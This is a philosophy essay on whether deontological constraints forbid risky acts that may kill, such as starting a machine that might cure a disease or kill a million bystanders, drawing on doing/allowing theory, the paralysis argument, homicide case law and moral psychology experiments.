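None of the five applies to what the laboratory does to the bystanders. Nothing threatens them until somebody presses the button, so there is no danger to redirect or accelerate, and the machine doesn't work by removing a defence or helping another killer. Enabling and accelerating become more important when several groups are racing to build the same technology. If the staff leave the machine off, however, they omit to save two million people from a disease they did not cause.

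### Foot, Quinn and Woollard on doing and allowing

This contrast matters only if killing is harder to justify than letting die, as the doctrine of doing and allowing holds. Woollard (2024), in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, counts Foot's and Quinn's accounts among the most prominent attempts to distinguish doing from allowing.

Foot thought of a harm as the end of a sequence of events. People can start the sequence, keep it going when it would have stopped, remove a barrier that would have stopped it, or fail to step in. She classified starting and sustaining as doing harm, and the other two as allowing it. (She called removing a barrier "enabling", but Alexander and Moore use that word for helping another killer.) The distinction between doing and allowing differs from the one between moving and keeping still. For example, an actor who fails to turn up generally spoils the performance.

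Foot explained the moral difference by appealing to rights. People have negative rights against interference and positive rights to help, and interfering with someone is usually harder to justify than not helping them. Being killed by the machine would violate the bystanders' negative rights, while the patients have at most a positive right to the cure.

Quinn tried to explain why negative rights should be stronger. If it were permissible to kill a man whenever others would gain more than he would lose, he would have no real say over what happened to him, because his safety would depend on how their gains compared with his loss. His body would seem to "belong to the human community". This argument fits the machine case well, because adding up expected lives protects the bystanders only if the total happens to come out in their favour.

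Quinn thought people can also kill without moving. He imagined a passenger who could stop a train before it crushes someone on the track, but lets it run because he wants to get where it is going. In Quinn's view the passenger kills the person, because the train is acting on his behalf. So the laboratory could not escape the constraint by setting the machine to start automatically at noon. If the staff let it start because they wanted the cure, and the bystanders died, the staff would have killed them.

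Frances Howard-Snyder objected that Quinn had shown only that people need some rights over their bodies that outweigh other people's needs, not that these should be negative rights. She argued that his reasoning would equally support giving priority to rights over the upper half of the body.

Woollard replies that doing harm imposes on the victim, because an unbroken sequence leads from the agent's behaviour to something that belongs to the victim. A rule against allowing harm would impose on people in another way, by requiring them to put their bodies or belongings at somebody else's service. Woollard argues that people's bodies are really their own only if they are protected against both kinds of imposition, so they need a constraint against doing harm and a permission to allow it.

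This is a better defence than Quinn's because it explains why the constraint and the permission belong together. But it supports the laboratory's two options unequally. The bystanders have a lot to lose from an imposition, while the staff hardly need protection from a demand to press a button. If anything justifies the staff in leaving two million people to die, it is the bystanders' claim, not their own.

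### Attacks on the distinction

James Rachels used two cases to argue that killing is no worse in itself than letting die. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones goes in to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and watches him die. Jones seems just as bad as Smith. Quinn replied that the doctrine is about how much justification an act needs. The police need less justification to enter a house than other people do, but an unjustified police raid is no better than an unjustified break-in by a neighbour. Likewise, letting someone die can be easier to justify than killing, but just as bad when unjustified.

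Bennett and Shelly Kagan attacked the distinction between doing and allowing harm. They argued that no account of it could both match what people mean by the terms and show why the difference should matter morally. Kagan considered a series of tests, including whether the harm would have happened if the agent had never existed. This test gives the right answer for ordinary drownings but not for a king who refuses to feed his starving younger brother. If the king had never existed, his brother would have inherited the throne and eaten well, yet the king plainly lets him starve and doesn't kill him. An alternative test is whether the harm would have happened if the agent had reacted differently. But by that test, anyone who lets a swimmer drown when they could have saved her has killed her.

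Bennett's own analysis is roughly that people do harm if most of the ways they could have moved would not have led to it, and allow harm if most of them would have. Someone who pours salt on a slug kills it, because almost any other movement would have left it alive. Someone who leaves a slug in the path of a car allows it to die, because almost any movement except picking it up has the same result. It is hard to see why the number of alternative movements should matter morally. Bennett thought that killing seems worse than letting die only because it is usually easier to avoid. Pressing a button is about as easy as not pressing it, so on his view the laboratory has no reason to count the bystanders' deaths more heavily than the patients'.

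Bennett's analysis has trouble with some simple cases, however. In one of Quinn's, a motion detector will set off a bomb that kills Bill if Henry moves at all. Almost every movement Henry could make leads to Bill's death, so Bennett has to say that Henry merely allows Bill to die if he waves his arm. In Howard-Snyder's example, an assassin called Sassan shoots his victim while a second assassin stands ready to do it if Sassan hesitates. Most of what Sassan could have done would also have ended in the victim's death, but Sassan obviously killed him. Bennett answered that the second shot would have come slightly later, so Sassan did make the victim die at that particular time. Howard-Snyder then changed the example so that both shots would have killed the victim at the same moment.

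These cases suggest that Bennett's distinction isn't the ordinary one. If so, the ordinary one may matter morally even if Bennett's is trivial. Defenders still have to answer Kagan's challenge, and Woollard's account has a weak point here. To classify the right cases as doing harm, she counts the absence of a barrier as part of the harmful sequence if the barrier belonged to the victim. A critic could object that her definition then relies on a moral judgement about ownership, when it was supposed to help explain the morality of doing harm.

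Woollard, in *Doing/Allowing and the Deliberative Requirement*, also gives an indirect defence of the distinction between doing and allowing harm, starting from Bennett's analysis. Nobody can think of every harm that might result from their behaviour, so people have a duty to take account of those that are easy to notice. Woollard argues that this duty makes the distinction morally significant even as Bennett draws it. The argument seems more useful for everyday carelessness than for the laboratory, whose staff have already noticed and counted both groups.

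### A verdict that arrives too late

Suppose two laboratories have identical machines and identical evidence, and both start their machines. One machine cures the disease and the other kills a million people. On the Act view, the second laboratory has broken one of the most serious moral rules and the first has not, although nobody at either laboratory could have known which outcome their machine would produce.

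A defender can accept this as a judgement relative to the facts, since people sometimes discover that they have done something terrible. But the staff have to decide before they know the facts, and, as *Absolutist AI* (2023) points out, a duty to avoid killing does not settle how much risk of killing is permissible. A duty that covers only acts that are certain to kill allows people to take enormous risks with each other's lives, while one that covers every act that might kill forbids many small and reasonable risks.

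Lazar's version of the expected-value method would give the staff an answer in advance, but it also makes the constraint one more value to be weighed in the calculation. Tenenbaum treats endangering people as a separate wrong, which is a departure from the Act view.

The delay between an act and its result also complicates the view. Suppose the staff have started the machine and then learn that it has failed, but still have time to get the bystanders out. If they do nothing, they don't kill anyone by their present conduct, but they let their earlier act become a killing. In a similar case from Jason Hanna, someone has poisoned a teapot and the victim hasn't drunk from it yet. If the poisoner can either warn the victim or save five strangers from drowning, it seems the poisoner must warn the victim, so failing to warn is worse than ordinary letting die. But the poisoner may not drive over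 an unconscious person to deliver the warning, even if five people are about to drink the tea, so failing to warn isn't as bad as killing. Defenders of the doctrine have to explain why letting one's earlier act kill should fall between the two.

Heidi Hurd raises a different objection, that the Act view condemns too many people. If the constraint forbids killing an innocent person, a negligent killing seems to breach it. A driver who glances at the radio and kills a cyclist would have broken the same near-absolute rule as a murderer, and would seem to deserve the serious blame that goes with breaking it. The pharmacist with the mislabelled bottle was not even negligent, but he too caused a death by a willed movement.

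The obvious reply is that breaking the rule is different from being to blame for breaking it. Quinn thought that blame for violating a right depends much more on the person's motive and the expected harm than on the strength of the right. On this approach the pharmacist has an excuse, the driver has a poor one and the murderer has none. This answers Hurd's complaint about blame, but it weakens the Act view. The expected harm is the same whether the machine works or fails, so the two laboratories deserve the same blame. The constraint then can't guide the staff beforehand or explain how to judge them afterwards. It still explains why the bystanders' families have been wronged if the machine fails. That matters, but many deontologists would want more from the constraint.

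### The paralysis argument

Hurd's driver hit somebody, but MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The paralysis argument*, raise a problem even for drivers who don't. They contend that if causing harm is especially hard to justify, people should hardly drive at all, or do much of anything else. They think this conclusion is absurd and that deontologists must therefore give something up. Nye reached a similar conclusion in 2014.

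The argument starts with the empirical claim that an ordinary act, such as driving to the supermarket to buy milk, has a significant chance of changing which children are conceived. The drive slightly speeds up or slows down other people's journeys, and some of these people will conceive a child that day. A difference of a few milliseconds is likely to change which of about 200 million sperm fertilises the egg, and so which child is born. MacAskill and Mogensen estimate that an action has probably altered a conception if it makes any difference to 700,000 days of people's lives, counting each person's day separately. A single drive may affect fewer days than that, but their argument requires only a significant chance of altering a conception.

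The new child will grow up and affect other people, including which children they have. An American motorist has three or four road accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in a thousand are fatal, so each extra motorist has roughly a 1% chance of being in a fatal one. As the changes spread, the trip for milk will cause some deaths that would not have happened otherwise. It will presumably prevent about as many, because some dangerous drivers who would have existed now won't.

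To show why the rescues do not offset the deaths, MacAskill and Mogensen describe a sealed box containing a pair of magic dice. Anyone who shakes the box gets a dollar. If the dice come up below their average, someone's life is saved, and otherwise someone dies. Most deontologists would not shake the box. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that going to the supermarket for a carton of milk is much the same gamble.

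Three moral claims turn this comparison into an argument:

1. Reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing equal harm. This is the doctrine of doing and allowing.
2. Reasons against doing harm are also stronger than reasons to do an equal amount of good. Kagan saw that deontologists need this as well. In a case of Foot's, a driver can reach five people in time to save them from the tide only by running over someone on a narrow path. He would be actively saving the five, so the first claim alone doesn't explain why he must not do it.
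3. There is no comparable advantage in doing good oneself. A person with one vial of medicine should not use it to save one patient if somebody else could use it to save five.

Suppose, for illustration, that driving and staying at home each lead to 1,000 unforeseen deaths and 1,000 unforeseen rescues. If the driver stays at home, he only allows these deaths and rescues, and they cancel out. If he drives, he causes them, and if each death he causes counts ten times as much as a rescue, the deaths count for 10,000 and the rescues for 1,000. Going out is then worse by the equivalent of 9,000 lives. Buying milk can't make up for that, and neither could saving a child, because the child's life and descendants would change the future even more.

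A weight of 10 was low enough to permit starting the machine when only the patients and the bystanders counted. Once unforeseen effects count too, the same weight would forbid it, mainly because the two million survivors would have children, drive cars and alter the lives of everyone who came after them. The danger to the bystanders would contribute little to that result. A deontologist who accepts the paralysis argument therefore can no longer explain what is special about that danger.

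### Ways out of paralysis

James Lenman holds that people should ordinarily disregard effects that even a very conscientious person could not foresee. "Foresee" is hard to define here, though the rule sounds like common sense. If it means knowing for certain, the rule permits reckless endangerment. If it means that the probability is above some fixed level, people could ignore a risk just below that level whether it threatened one person or a million. MacAskill and Mogensen conclude that the probability has to be weighed against the seriousness of the harm, as their argument already does.

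Other replies are that the act leads to harm through other people's free choices, and that the causal chain is so long and complicated that some link in it will probably not meet Woollard's conditions for doing harm. MacAskill and Mogensen answer the first with an arms trader who sells weapons to a dictator, knowing that the regime will murder civilians with them. The trader seems to take an active part in the harm, though others pull the triggers. MacAskill and Mogensen's answer to the second is a conjuror's box with millions of hidden mechanisms. Pressing a button on top will leave a particular member of the audience dead, and anyone who presses it has plainly killed that person. These are good counterexamples to a general rule, but the trader and the person at the box both know that people will die and roughly who they are. The milk buyer knows neither of these things, so the counterexamples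 may not apply to that case.

A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *deontology the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, compares driving with delaying a bank robber. A driver who cuts the robber off in traffic makes the robbery happen a few minutes late and go a little differently, but hasn't harmed the victims. Perhaps changing which children are born by driving is no worse. The comparison works if the same people suffer much the same harm. It is less convincing if the delay leads the robber to shoot a customer who would otherwise have gone home, and the paralysis argument is about such deaths.

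The same post argues that the asymmetry between harm and benefit may be too weak to produce paralysis. Most deontologists think having a child is permissible, though it changes the future as much as anything a person can do. If the good that people cause greatly exceeds the harm, their ordinary acts may be permissible too. But Southan points out in *Summary* that, on the third moral claim, allowing good is as valuable as doing it, so large unforeseen benefits are no reason to get up if sitting still would lead to equally large ones. At most, the benefits could show that getting up is permissible, not that it is as good as staying put.

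Staying still may not satisfy the constraint either, since it can be a way of doing harm. In one of Bennett's cases, an earthquake throws one person on top of another, who will suffocate unless the first person moves. MacAskill and Mogensen admit that they are therefore not fully confident that their argument requires immobility. But they suspect that if it doesn't, it requires something nearly as bad, such as never planning anything and giving in to every impulse.

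Their preferred escape is for people to devote their lives to improving the very long-term future, where the expected benefits might be large enough to outweigh even heavily weighted harms. This would make deontology as demanding as consequentialism, and it might not work. The forum post objects that anything that makes a long human future more likely also makes futures with astronomical amounts of suffering more likely. If the asymmetry is strong enough to forbid a trip to the supermarket, it may well forbid taking that risk too.

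The most promising response limits the constraint to acts that make somebody's prospects worse. In *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, Unruh (2023) defends the view that if behaviour does not increase anyone's risk of harm, as judged beforehand, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. As far as anyone can tell, the unforeseen effects of buying milk are as likely to save any given person as to kill them. The machine increases each bystander's risk, so the constraint still applies to it in full. Deontologists who worry about the machine but not about buying milk have good reason to want this result.

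Unruh's view has a drawback that MacAskill and Mogensen had pointed out in discussing a similar proposal. They adapt a case of Kamm's in which a town considers buying an ambulance with an on-board AI. The AI will prevent the ambulance from stopping for a pedestrian if running him over is necessary to save a larger number of patients inside. Everyone in the town is equally likely to be a pedestrian or a patient, so the ambulance might improve everyone's chances of survival. Many people still think it would be wrong for the town to use it, but Unruh's view seems to remove the special objection to doing so.

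A deontologist could also limit the constraint to intended harm. *The Paralysis of Deontology? (2021)*, a blog post, credits this suggestion to David O'Brien. The milk buyer doesn't intend any of the distant deaths or use them as a means, so a constraint based on double effect would not forbid the trip. But it would not forbid Foot's driver from running over the person on the path either, since that death is also a side effect. Deontologists who want to forbid this need another rule about causing harm, and the paralysis argument may apply to that rule too. The post suggests that they object to the driver and not to the milk buyer mainly because they can picture the person on the path. If so, they have to explain why being easy to picture would give someone a stronger claim not to be killed.

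## The view that only intended killing is forbidden, and what law and experiments suggest

The best-known defenders of the Combined view are the American legal philosophers Michael Moore and Heidi Hurd. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that people have a duty not to murder, which means not to kill in carrying out an intention to kill. In *Patrolling the borders of consequentialist justifications*, Moore (2008) treats this as a question of which acts constraints govern and which acts people may justify by their good results.

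The view avoids one difficulty for each of the simpler views. A negligent driver who kills a cyclist does not intend to kill, so he does not breach the same constraint as a murderer. Someone who intends to kill but never does so does not breach it either. This covers Kavka's deterrer, who sincerely threatens to retaliate and never has to. An officer at a missile base breaches the constraint only if he fires and people die.

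The words "in execution of" matter too. Roderick Chisholm imagined a nephew who sets off by car to kill his uncle and, in his agitation, drives so badly that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The nephew intended to kill his uncle and did, but the killing was an accident. Hurd and Moore (2002) point out in *Negligence in the Air* that a court deciding whether someone caused a harm intentionally has to ask whether the harm is of the type he intended. A man who throws a rock at a person and breaks a neighbour's window instead has not broken it intentionally.

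On the Combined view, a sniper who misses hasn't breached the constraint either, because he has killed nobody. Moore can still blame him severely, because Moore distinguishes the wrong someone does from how culpable the person is. But the Combined view inherits a weakness from each of its parts. Like the Intention view, it implies that the technician who hates the bystanders breaches the constraint if she presses the button in order to kill them, while her well-meaning colleague would not. As on the Act view, though, she breaches it only if the machine fails.

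A narrow constraint has the advantage of rarely conflicting with other duties. Neither the person at the trolley switch nor the laboratory has to choose between two murders. But a narrow constraint is also easier to get around. The legal scholar Leo Katz uses the word "avoision" for legalistic manoeuvres that keep to the letter of a rule while defeating its point, and people can evade a rule with two conditions by avoiding either one.

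### A gamble with a million lives

On the Combined view, the constraint does not stop the laboratory from starting the machine. It also would not stop someone from starting the same machine to win a bet, because the gambler wants the money, not the deaths, and would be relieved if everybody survived. The probability of death makes no difference. Foot's merchants know that their oil will kill people, but they don't sell it in order to kill, so the constraint does not cover them either, even though its defenders describe it as a ban on murder.

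Defenders answer that an act outside the constraint can still be gravely wrong. They hold that consequentialism determines what people should do wherever no constraint or special permission applies. Starting the machine for a bet kills 100,000 people in expectation and does almost no good, so it is gravely wrong. The merchants' profits do not come close to justifying their customers' deaths.

Moore has worked out part of this answer in his writing on negligence. *Reluctant Pluralist* (Simons 2015) traces how Moore builds on a formula of the American judge Learned Hand, which compares the burden of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss it would cause. Moore extends the comparison to all the harms and benefits that someone risks by acting without the precaution. He groups reckless wrongdoers, who take risks consciously, with intentional ones, because both choose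 to do wrong, and thinks that merely negligent people are much less culpable.

This answer deals well with gambles that have no good purpose. It is much less reassuring about gambles that do. Suppose the disease threatens 120,000 people instead of two million, while the danger to the million bystanders stays the same. Starting the machine now saves 108,000 people in expectation and kills 100,000. The default rule therefore tells the laboratory to go ahead, for an expected gain of 8,000 lives. The same theory forbids a surgeon to kill one person for his organs even if that would certainly save five. A moderate who would refuse to kill one person on purpose to save a hundred would also have to approve of this gamble with a million. (Many deontologists think people have permissions not to bring about the best outcome, so the staff might be free to refuse. But the bystanders' safety would then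 depend on whether the staff chose to use their permission.)

The answer also weakens the bystanders' complaint. One attraction of deontology is that it explains why particular people have standing to hold a wrongdoer to account: he owed them a duty. The bystanders would presumably say that the gambler wronged them, but if the only objection to his gamble is that its expected results are worse than the alternative's, it is hard to see why they have a complaint that everyone else lacks.

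Moore and Hurd could improve on this by adding a separate, non-consequentialist rule about risk. According to Simons, their later joint work leaves open whether the balancing of risks and benefits has to be consequentialist. Adding the rule seems to be their best course, but they would then be conceding that a ban on intended killing is only part of what deontologists need, and the less important part in the machine case.

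### Murder without an intention to kill

The Combined view's constraint is described as a ban on murder, so it can be compared with legal definitions of murder, such as the one in the Model Penal Code. The American Law Institute published the Code in 1962 as a pattern for state legislatures. Section 2.02, which appears in UMKC School of Law's *Model Penal Code*, distinguishes four mental states, which the homicide provisions use to grade killings.

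| Mental state | What it means when someone dies | Offence |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the death was the person's conscious object | Murder |
| Knowledge | The person was aware that the death was practically certain | Murder |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk of death | Manslaughter, or murder in extreme cases |
| Negligence | The person should have been aware of such a risk but was not | Negligent homicide |

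Recklessness and negligence also require a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would act. A reckless killing becomes murder when the circumstances show "extreme indifference to the value of human life".

The Code's concept of murder is therefore wider than Moore and Hurd's constraint. It includes people who know they will kill but do not aim to, and some who only risk killing. A tactical bomber who is practically certain that civilians will die has the mental state for murder, and is a murderer unless he has a legal justification, which Foot's merchants lack.

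In another respect, however, the Code resembles the Combined view. Its definition of recklessness includes the word "unjustifiable", so deciding whether someone was reckless requires asking what the risk was for. Its definition of purpose has no such word, so someone who kills on purpose has to look for a justification elsewhere in the law. The Code therefore weighs risks from the start but treats purposeful killing as an offence first and considers any justification later, which is roughly how Moore and Hurd think morality works.

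*Commonwealth v. Malone*, which the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania decided in 1946, is the classic case of murder by taking a risk, without intent to kill. According to PastPaperHero's *Commonwealth v. Malone*, James Malone, seventeen, was staying with the family of William Long, thirteen. Malone got a revolver and Long found a cartridge. Malone suggested a game of "Russian poker", and Long agreed. Malone put the gun to Long and pulled the trigger three times. It fired on the third pull, and Long died two days later. Malone said he had loaded the cartridge so that the gun would not go off, and that he had meant no harm. A jury still convicted him of second-degree murder, and he received a sentence of five to ten years.

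The court upheld the conviction. It reasoned that pulling the trigger three times on a five-chamber revolver with one cartridge made a shot at least 60% likely, and that someone who does this for no good reason shows the malice that murder requires. *Commonwealth v. Santos* (2006), a law-review note, quotes a Pennsylvania jury instruction that includes "hardness of heart" and "recklessness of consequences" among the signs of malice, which here does not mean spite.

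Pennsylvania's courts do not treat every fatal risk this way. In FindLaw's *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Danielle Nicole Packer*, the state's supreme court took the case of a driver who had inhaled an intoxicating gas and killed another motorist, to reaffirm the difference between ordinary recklessness and malice. It upheld her murder conviction because she knew from experience that the gas would quickly incapacitate her. Drunk drivers who kill someone are usually not guilty of murder. But the driver in Supreme Court of Pennsylvania's *Commonwealth v. Peters* (2026) had nearly twice the legal limit of alcohol in his blood and had been travelling at 113 miles per hour. The court affirmed two convictions for third-degree murder in May 2026, according to NoticeRegistry's *Commonwealth v. Peters* (2026).

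None of these cases refutes Moore and Hurd. Malone was playing a game and Peters was driving home drunk, so what they did was wrong on consequentialist grounds and also under the Combined view's default rule. The hard case would be someone who took an enormous risk for an excellent reason, but such people are seldom prosecuted.

### How much foresight amounts to intention

Murder in English law requires an intention to kill or to cause really serious injury. There is no separate category of murder by extreme indifference, so judges had to decide whether someone who foresees a death without wanting it can count as intending it. The House of Lords' *Regina v. Woollin* (1998) reviews nearly forty years of their attempts to settle this.

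In *Hyam* (1975), a woman set fire to the house of her rival in love and killed the rival's children. The trial judge told the jury to convict her of murder if she knew the fire was highly likely to cause death or serious injury. The Law Lords upheld her conviction by three votes to two, but the three gave different reasons. One accepted the judge's test, another thought it enough that she knew death or serious injury was probable, and the third thought it enough that she realised there was a serious risk.

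In *Regina v. Moloney* (1985), the House of Lords narrowed the test to something close to moral certainty. Lord Bridge gave the example of a man who boards a plane he knows is going to Manchester. The man intends to travel there, even if he is only trying to escape pursuit and Manchester is the last place he wants to be. Unfortunately, Lord Bridge also suggested that juries ask whether death was a "natural consequence" of what the defendant did, without mentioning probability.

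The suggestion caused problems within a year, in *Hancock*. Two striking miners pushed a concrete block off a bridge to block the road and frighten a colleague who was going to work. The block killed the colleague's taxi driver. The jury followed the "natural consequence" guidance and convicted the miners of murder, but the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions, and the Law Lords agreed that the guidance was misleading. In *Nedrick* (1986), which also concerned a child's death by arson, the Court of Appeal adopted foresight of a virtual certainty as the test.

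Woollin had lost his temper and thrown his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing the baby's skull. The prosecution accepted that he hadn't wanted to kill or seriously injure him. The judge told the jury that they could convict if he must have realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The House of Lords held that this wording blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and replaced his murder conviction with one for manslaughter. Lord Steyn summarised the correct position as "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result".

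Philosophers who rely on double effect cannot accept that sentence as an account of intention, because it implies that the tactical bomber intends civilian deaths. It doesn't imply the same about the laboratory, because a 0.1 chance is far from a virtual certainty and the test takes no account of how many people are in danger. By this test, someone who knowingly ran a 50% risk of killing a million people, without meaning to hurt any of them, would not be a murderer if those people died.

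Lord Steyn considered a smaller version of this problem, in which a terrorist's bomb kills a member of the bomb-disposal team. The terrorist may not have foreseen that death as virtually certain, and so may escape a murder conviction. Lord Steyn thought this acceptable because manslaughter can also carry a life sentence. That is a sensible reason for a judge, who needs a rule that juries can apply and has another offence available, but it doesn't settle the moral question of whether such a person has done something less wrong than murder.

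### Accepting a possible death

German courts consider the defendant's attitude to the risk as well as its size. Under German law, what lawyers call conditional intent is enough to make a killing intentional. *4 StR 482/19* (2020), a judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH), defines it in two parts. The person must recognise that death is a possible and not entirely remote result of the act, and must approve of the death or at least come to terms with it for the sake of the goal, even if it is unwelcome. Someone who recognises the same danger but seriously trusts, rather than vaguely hopes, that nobody will die is guilty only of conscious negligence.

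The case began shortly after midnight on 1 February 2016, when two men in powerful cars met by chance at a red light on the Kurfürstendamm, one of Berlin's main shopping streets, and agreed to race. After two sprints, they began a longer race of about 1.6 kilometres. One driver, whom the court calls H., was behind as he came out of the last bend. The next light was red, and buildings hid the cross street. He could still have stopped, but he accelerated to win. He entered the junction at 160 to 170 kilometres per hour, where the limit was 50, and hit a car that had a green light. Its driver died at the scene.

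The Berlin regional court convicted both racers of murder in 2017. The Federal Court overturned the convictions the next year, largely because the trial court had found that the drivers accepted a possible death at a point when they could no longer avoid the crash. An attitude formed after the decisive act cannot guide it, much as Chisholm's nephew did not carry out his plan by having an accident. In 2019, the court in a second trial found that H. had accepted the risk when he accelerated, and convicted both men again.

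H. argued that he could hardly have accepted a crash for the sake of winning, because he had to get through the junction without crashing to win the race. The court answered that he knew a serious accident could lose him the race, but wanted to win so badly that he was indifferent to what else might happen. It also considered the danger to H. himself, since a driver who knowingly risks his own life probably trusts that things will go well. But H. expected the front of his modern car to hit the weaker side of another car, and felt so safe that he wasn't wearing a seat belt.

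The court upheld his murder conviction in 2020, relying on his base motives and on how he had exploited an unsuspecting victim. It set aside the conviction of the other driver, N., whose car had not hit the victim, because the trial court had not shown that the men's agreement to race ever became an agreement to kill. A Berlin court later convicted N. of attempted murder instead. H. complained to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court that the law was too vague. The BVerfG's *2 BvR 1404/20* (2022) rejected his complaint, finding the case law settled enough despite some unclear boundaries and criticism from scholars. Judges still disagree about how to apply that case law to racers. The BGH's *4 StR 441/25* (2026) set aside at least part of a judgment that had convicted another man of murder after a fatal illegal race.

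The German definition of conditional intent fits the laboratory case closely. The staff know that a million people may die, don't want it to happen, and decide to proceed for the sake of the cure. If they have come to terms with the possible deaths, they have conditional intent. If they seriously trust that the machine will work, they may not. Pressing the same button at the same probability of disaster could then count as intentional killing for a clear-sighted director and as negligence for an optimistic one. That seems unfair to the clear-sighted director, who is at least honest about the danger. The courts reduce this problem by treating the objective danger as strong evidence of what a person accepted, though they hold that it never settles the question alone.

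A defender of the Combined view might also use the doctrine to bring the machine within the constraint, by counting acceptance of a possible death as a kind of intention. But the passer-by at the trolley switch also accepts the lone workman's death, and a tactical bomber accepts the deaths of civilians. If intention were defined this broadly, the constraint would forbid most of what the Combined view was meant to permit. Moore and Hurd have good reason to keep the strict sense of intention and look for another rule about risk.

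### What the law can show about morality

The three legal systems would probably classify the same gamble differently, but whether it is morally wrong is unlikely to depend on the country. Some of their differences come from practical aims. Lord Steyn wanted a direction simple enough for juries. In England, intending serious injury is enough for murder, even if the defendant never considered that the victim might die. A legislature may also widen an offence because intentions are hard to prove or because it wants to deter people.

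Still, the law is better evidence than a philosopher's imaginary case in at least one way, since judges have to decide about real people and defend the result to others who disagree. They have repeatedly found it hard to limit the gravest kind of homicide to people who aim to kill. This counts against treating reckless killing as generally less serious. But it doesn't show that reckless and deliberate killers break the same moral rule, because courts may group them together for being similarly culpable, which Moore could accept.

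### How people judge intended and accidental harm

Psychologists have asked large numbers of people about cases like these, though mostly ones in which the deaths are certain. Fiery Cushman, Liane Young and Marc Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, gave visitors to a website pairs of stories that differed in one respect. People judged harm by action worse than harm by omission, and harm as a means worse than harm as a side effect. When asked, participants could adequately justify roughly 80% of the differences they drew between action and omission, but only about a third of those between means and side effect. So people seem to respond to the distinction behind double effect without knowing it. A defender may take this as a sign that the distinction is basic to moral judgment, while a critic may conclude that nobody has reasoned their way to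 it.

Both findings give some support to the simpler views. The Combined view needs evidence that the two factors work together, and the closest evidence suggests a different combination. In *Pushing Moral Buttons* (2009), Joshua Greene and colleagues asked Americans about a man on a footbridge whose body would stop a trolley and save five people. Only 31% approved of pushing him off, but 63% approved of dropping him through a trapdoor by remote control. In another version, 81% approved when the rescuer had to run along a narrow bridge to reach a switch and knocked a man off on the way. Participants objected most when someone both used physical force on a person and treated him as a means.

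On the Combined view, the push and the trapdoor should be equally bad, because both kill the man to stop the trolley and carry out the same plan. It is hard to believe that using one's own muscles makes the moral difference, so this result gives us reason to be careful about intuitions in trolley cases generally. It may also help explain why starting a machine feels less like killing than it should.

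Bence Bago and colleagues (2022), in *Situational Factors Shape Moral Judgements in the Trolley Dilemma*, repeated these experiments with 27,502 people in 45 countries. People in all three groups of countries (Western, Eastern and Southern) judged killing less acceptable when it involved physical force. The earlier interaction between physical force and intention also reappeared in the Western group, but the evidence from the other two was inconclusive. The study therefore does not firmly support the claim that people everywhere draw the line at intended killing.

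In *Crime and Punishment*, Cushman (2008) varied what an agent wanted, what she believed and what happened. In one set of stories, a student is welding metal with a partner in a sculpture class. The stories differ in whether she wants to burn her partner's hand, whether she believes that welding will burn it, and whether it does. Judgements of whether she acted wrongly depended mainly on her mental state, and her belief mattered more than her desire. Judgements of how much blame or punishment she deserved also depended on the outcome.

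These results fit badly with a constraint that applies only to people who intend harm, because participants condemned Jenny for going ahead when she believed she would hurt someone. They also suggest why the Act view can seem right about the laboratory after an accident and wrong before it. People may be judging blame after the accident and permissibility before it. But Jenny either expects the burn or doesn't, while the laboratory believes only that there is a 0.1 chance of disaster.

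In *Moral Hindsight* (2017), Nadine Fleischhut, Björn Meder and Gerd Gigerenzer studied cases closer to the laboratory's position, in which an action might have harmful side effects. Compared with participants who did not know whether the harm would occur, those who learned that it had occurred judged the action less permissible, and those who learned that it hadn't judged it more permissible. Knowing the outcome distorted everyone's estimates of how likely the harm had been, but it changed the moral verdicts only of participants who said they cared most about weighing costs and benefits.

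Many people judging the laboratory afterwards would therefore probably remember the risk as higher than 0.1 if the machine had killed a million people, and as low if it had cured the disease. Their opinions are a poor guide to whether the staff were entitled to take the risk.

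## The view that endangering people is itself forbidden

People change their minds about a gamble once they know how it turned out, so it helps to consider one that turned out well. Suppose a man enters a sleeping stranger's bedroom with a six-chamber revolver holding one bullet. He spins the cylinder, aims at her head and pulls the trigger, but the gun doesn't fire. She never learns of it, and he never does it again. This is a case of pure risk, meaning a risk imposed on someone that doesn't end in harm.

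On the Act view, he has not breached the constraint, because she is alive. Nor has he breached it on the Intention view or the Combined view, provided he wanted only the thrill of the game. Yet almost everyone thinks he did something terrible to her.

Thomson's work on such cases raises a puzzle about which of the sleeper's rights the man infringed. Martin Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, points out that the man's act has the usual signs of a rights infringement. No amount of fun could justify it, a third party could use force to stop him, and the state could punish him, perhaps severely. But he didn't infringe the sleeper's right not to be harmed, because he didn't harm her. The obvious solution is that she also has a right not to be put at risk. Philosophers who accept this still have to explain why being put at risk is bad for her even when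 no harm results.

### Is being at risk a harm?

One explanation is that the risk did harm her after all. Bowen (2022) observes in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'* that this would be convenient, because philosophers already use harm to explain when the state may restrict people, how strong a right is and how much force is proportionate in self-defence.

The legal scholar Claire Finkelstein defended this explanation in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003). People want not to be at risk, and many theories of well-being hold that a person's life goes worse when such a desire is frustrated, even if the person never finds out. Some critics replied that people are often wrong about what is good for them, so only fully informed desires should count. A fully informed sleeper would know that the chamber was empty and would have nothing to object to. Bowen thinks Finkelstein can answer this objection by counting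 only the information available before the trigger is pulled.

Bowen's own objection is that people usually want to avoid risk only because they want to avoid harm. A man may hope for snow so that he can ski, but if it snows and he never skis, the snow has done him no good. In the same way, the sleeper loses nothing when someone frustrates her desire for safety without hurting her. A few people may want safety for its own sake, but it would be strange if roulette were seriously wrong only when someone played it on those people.

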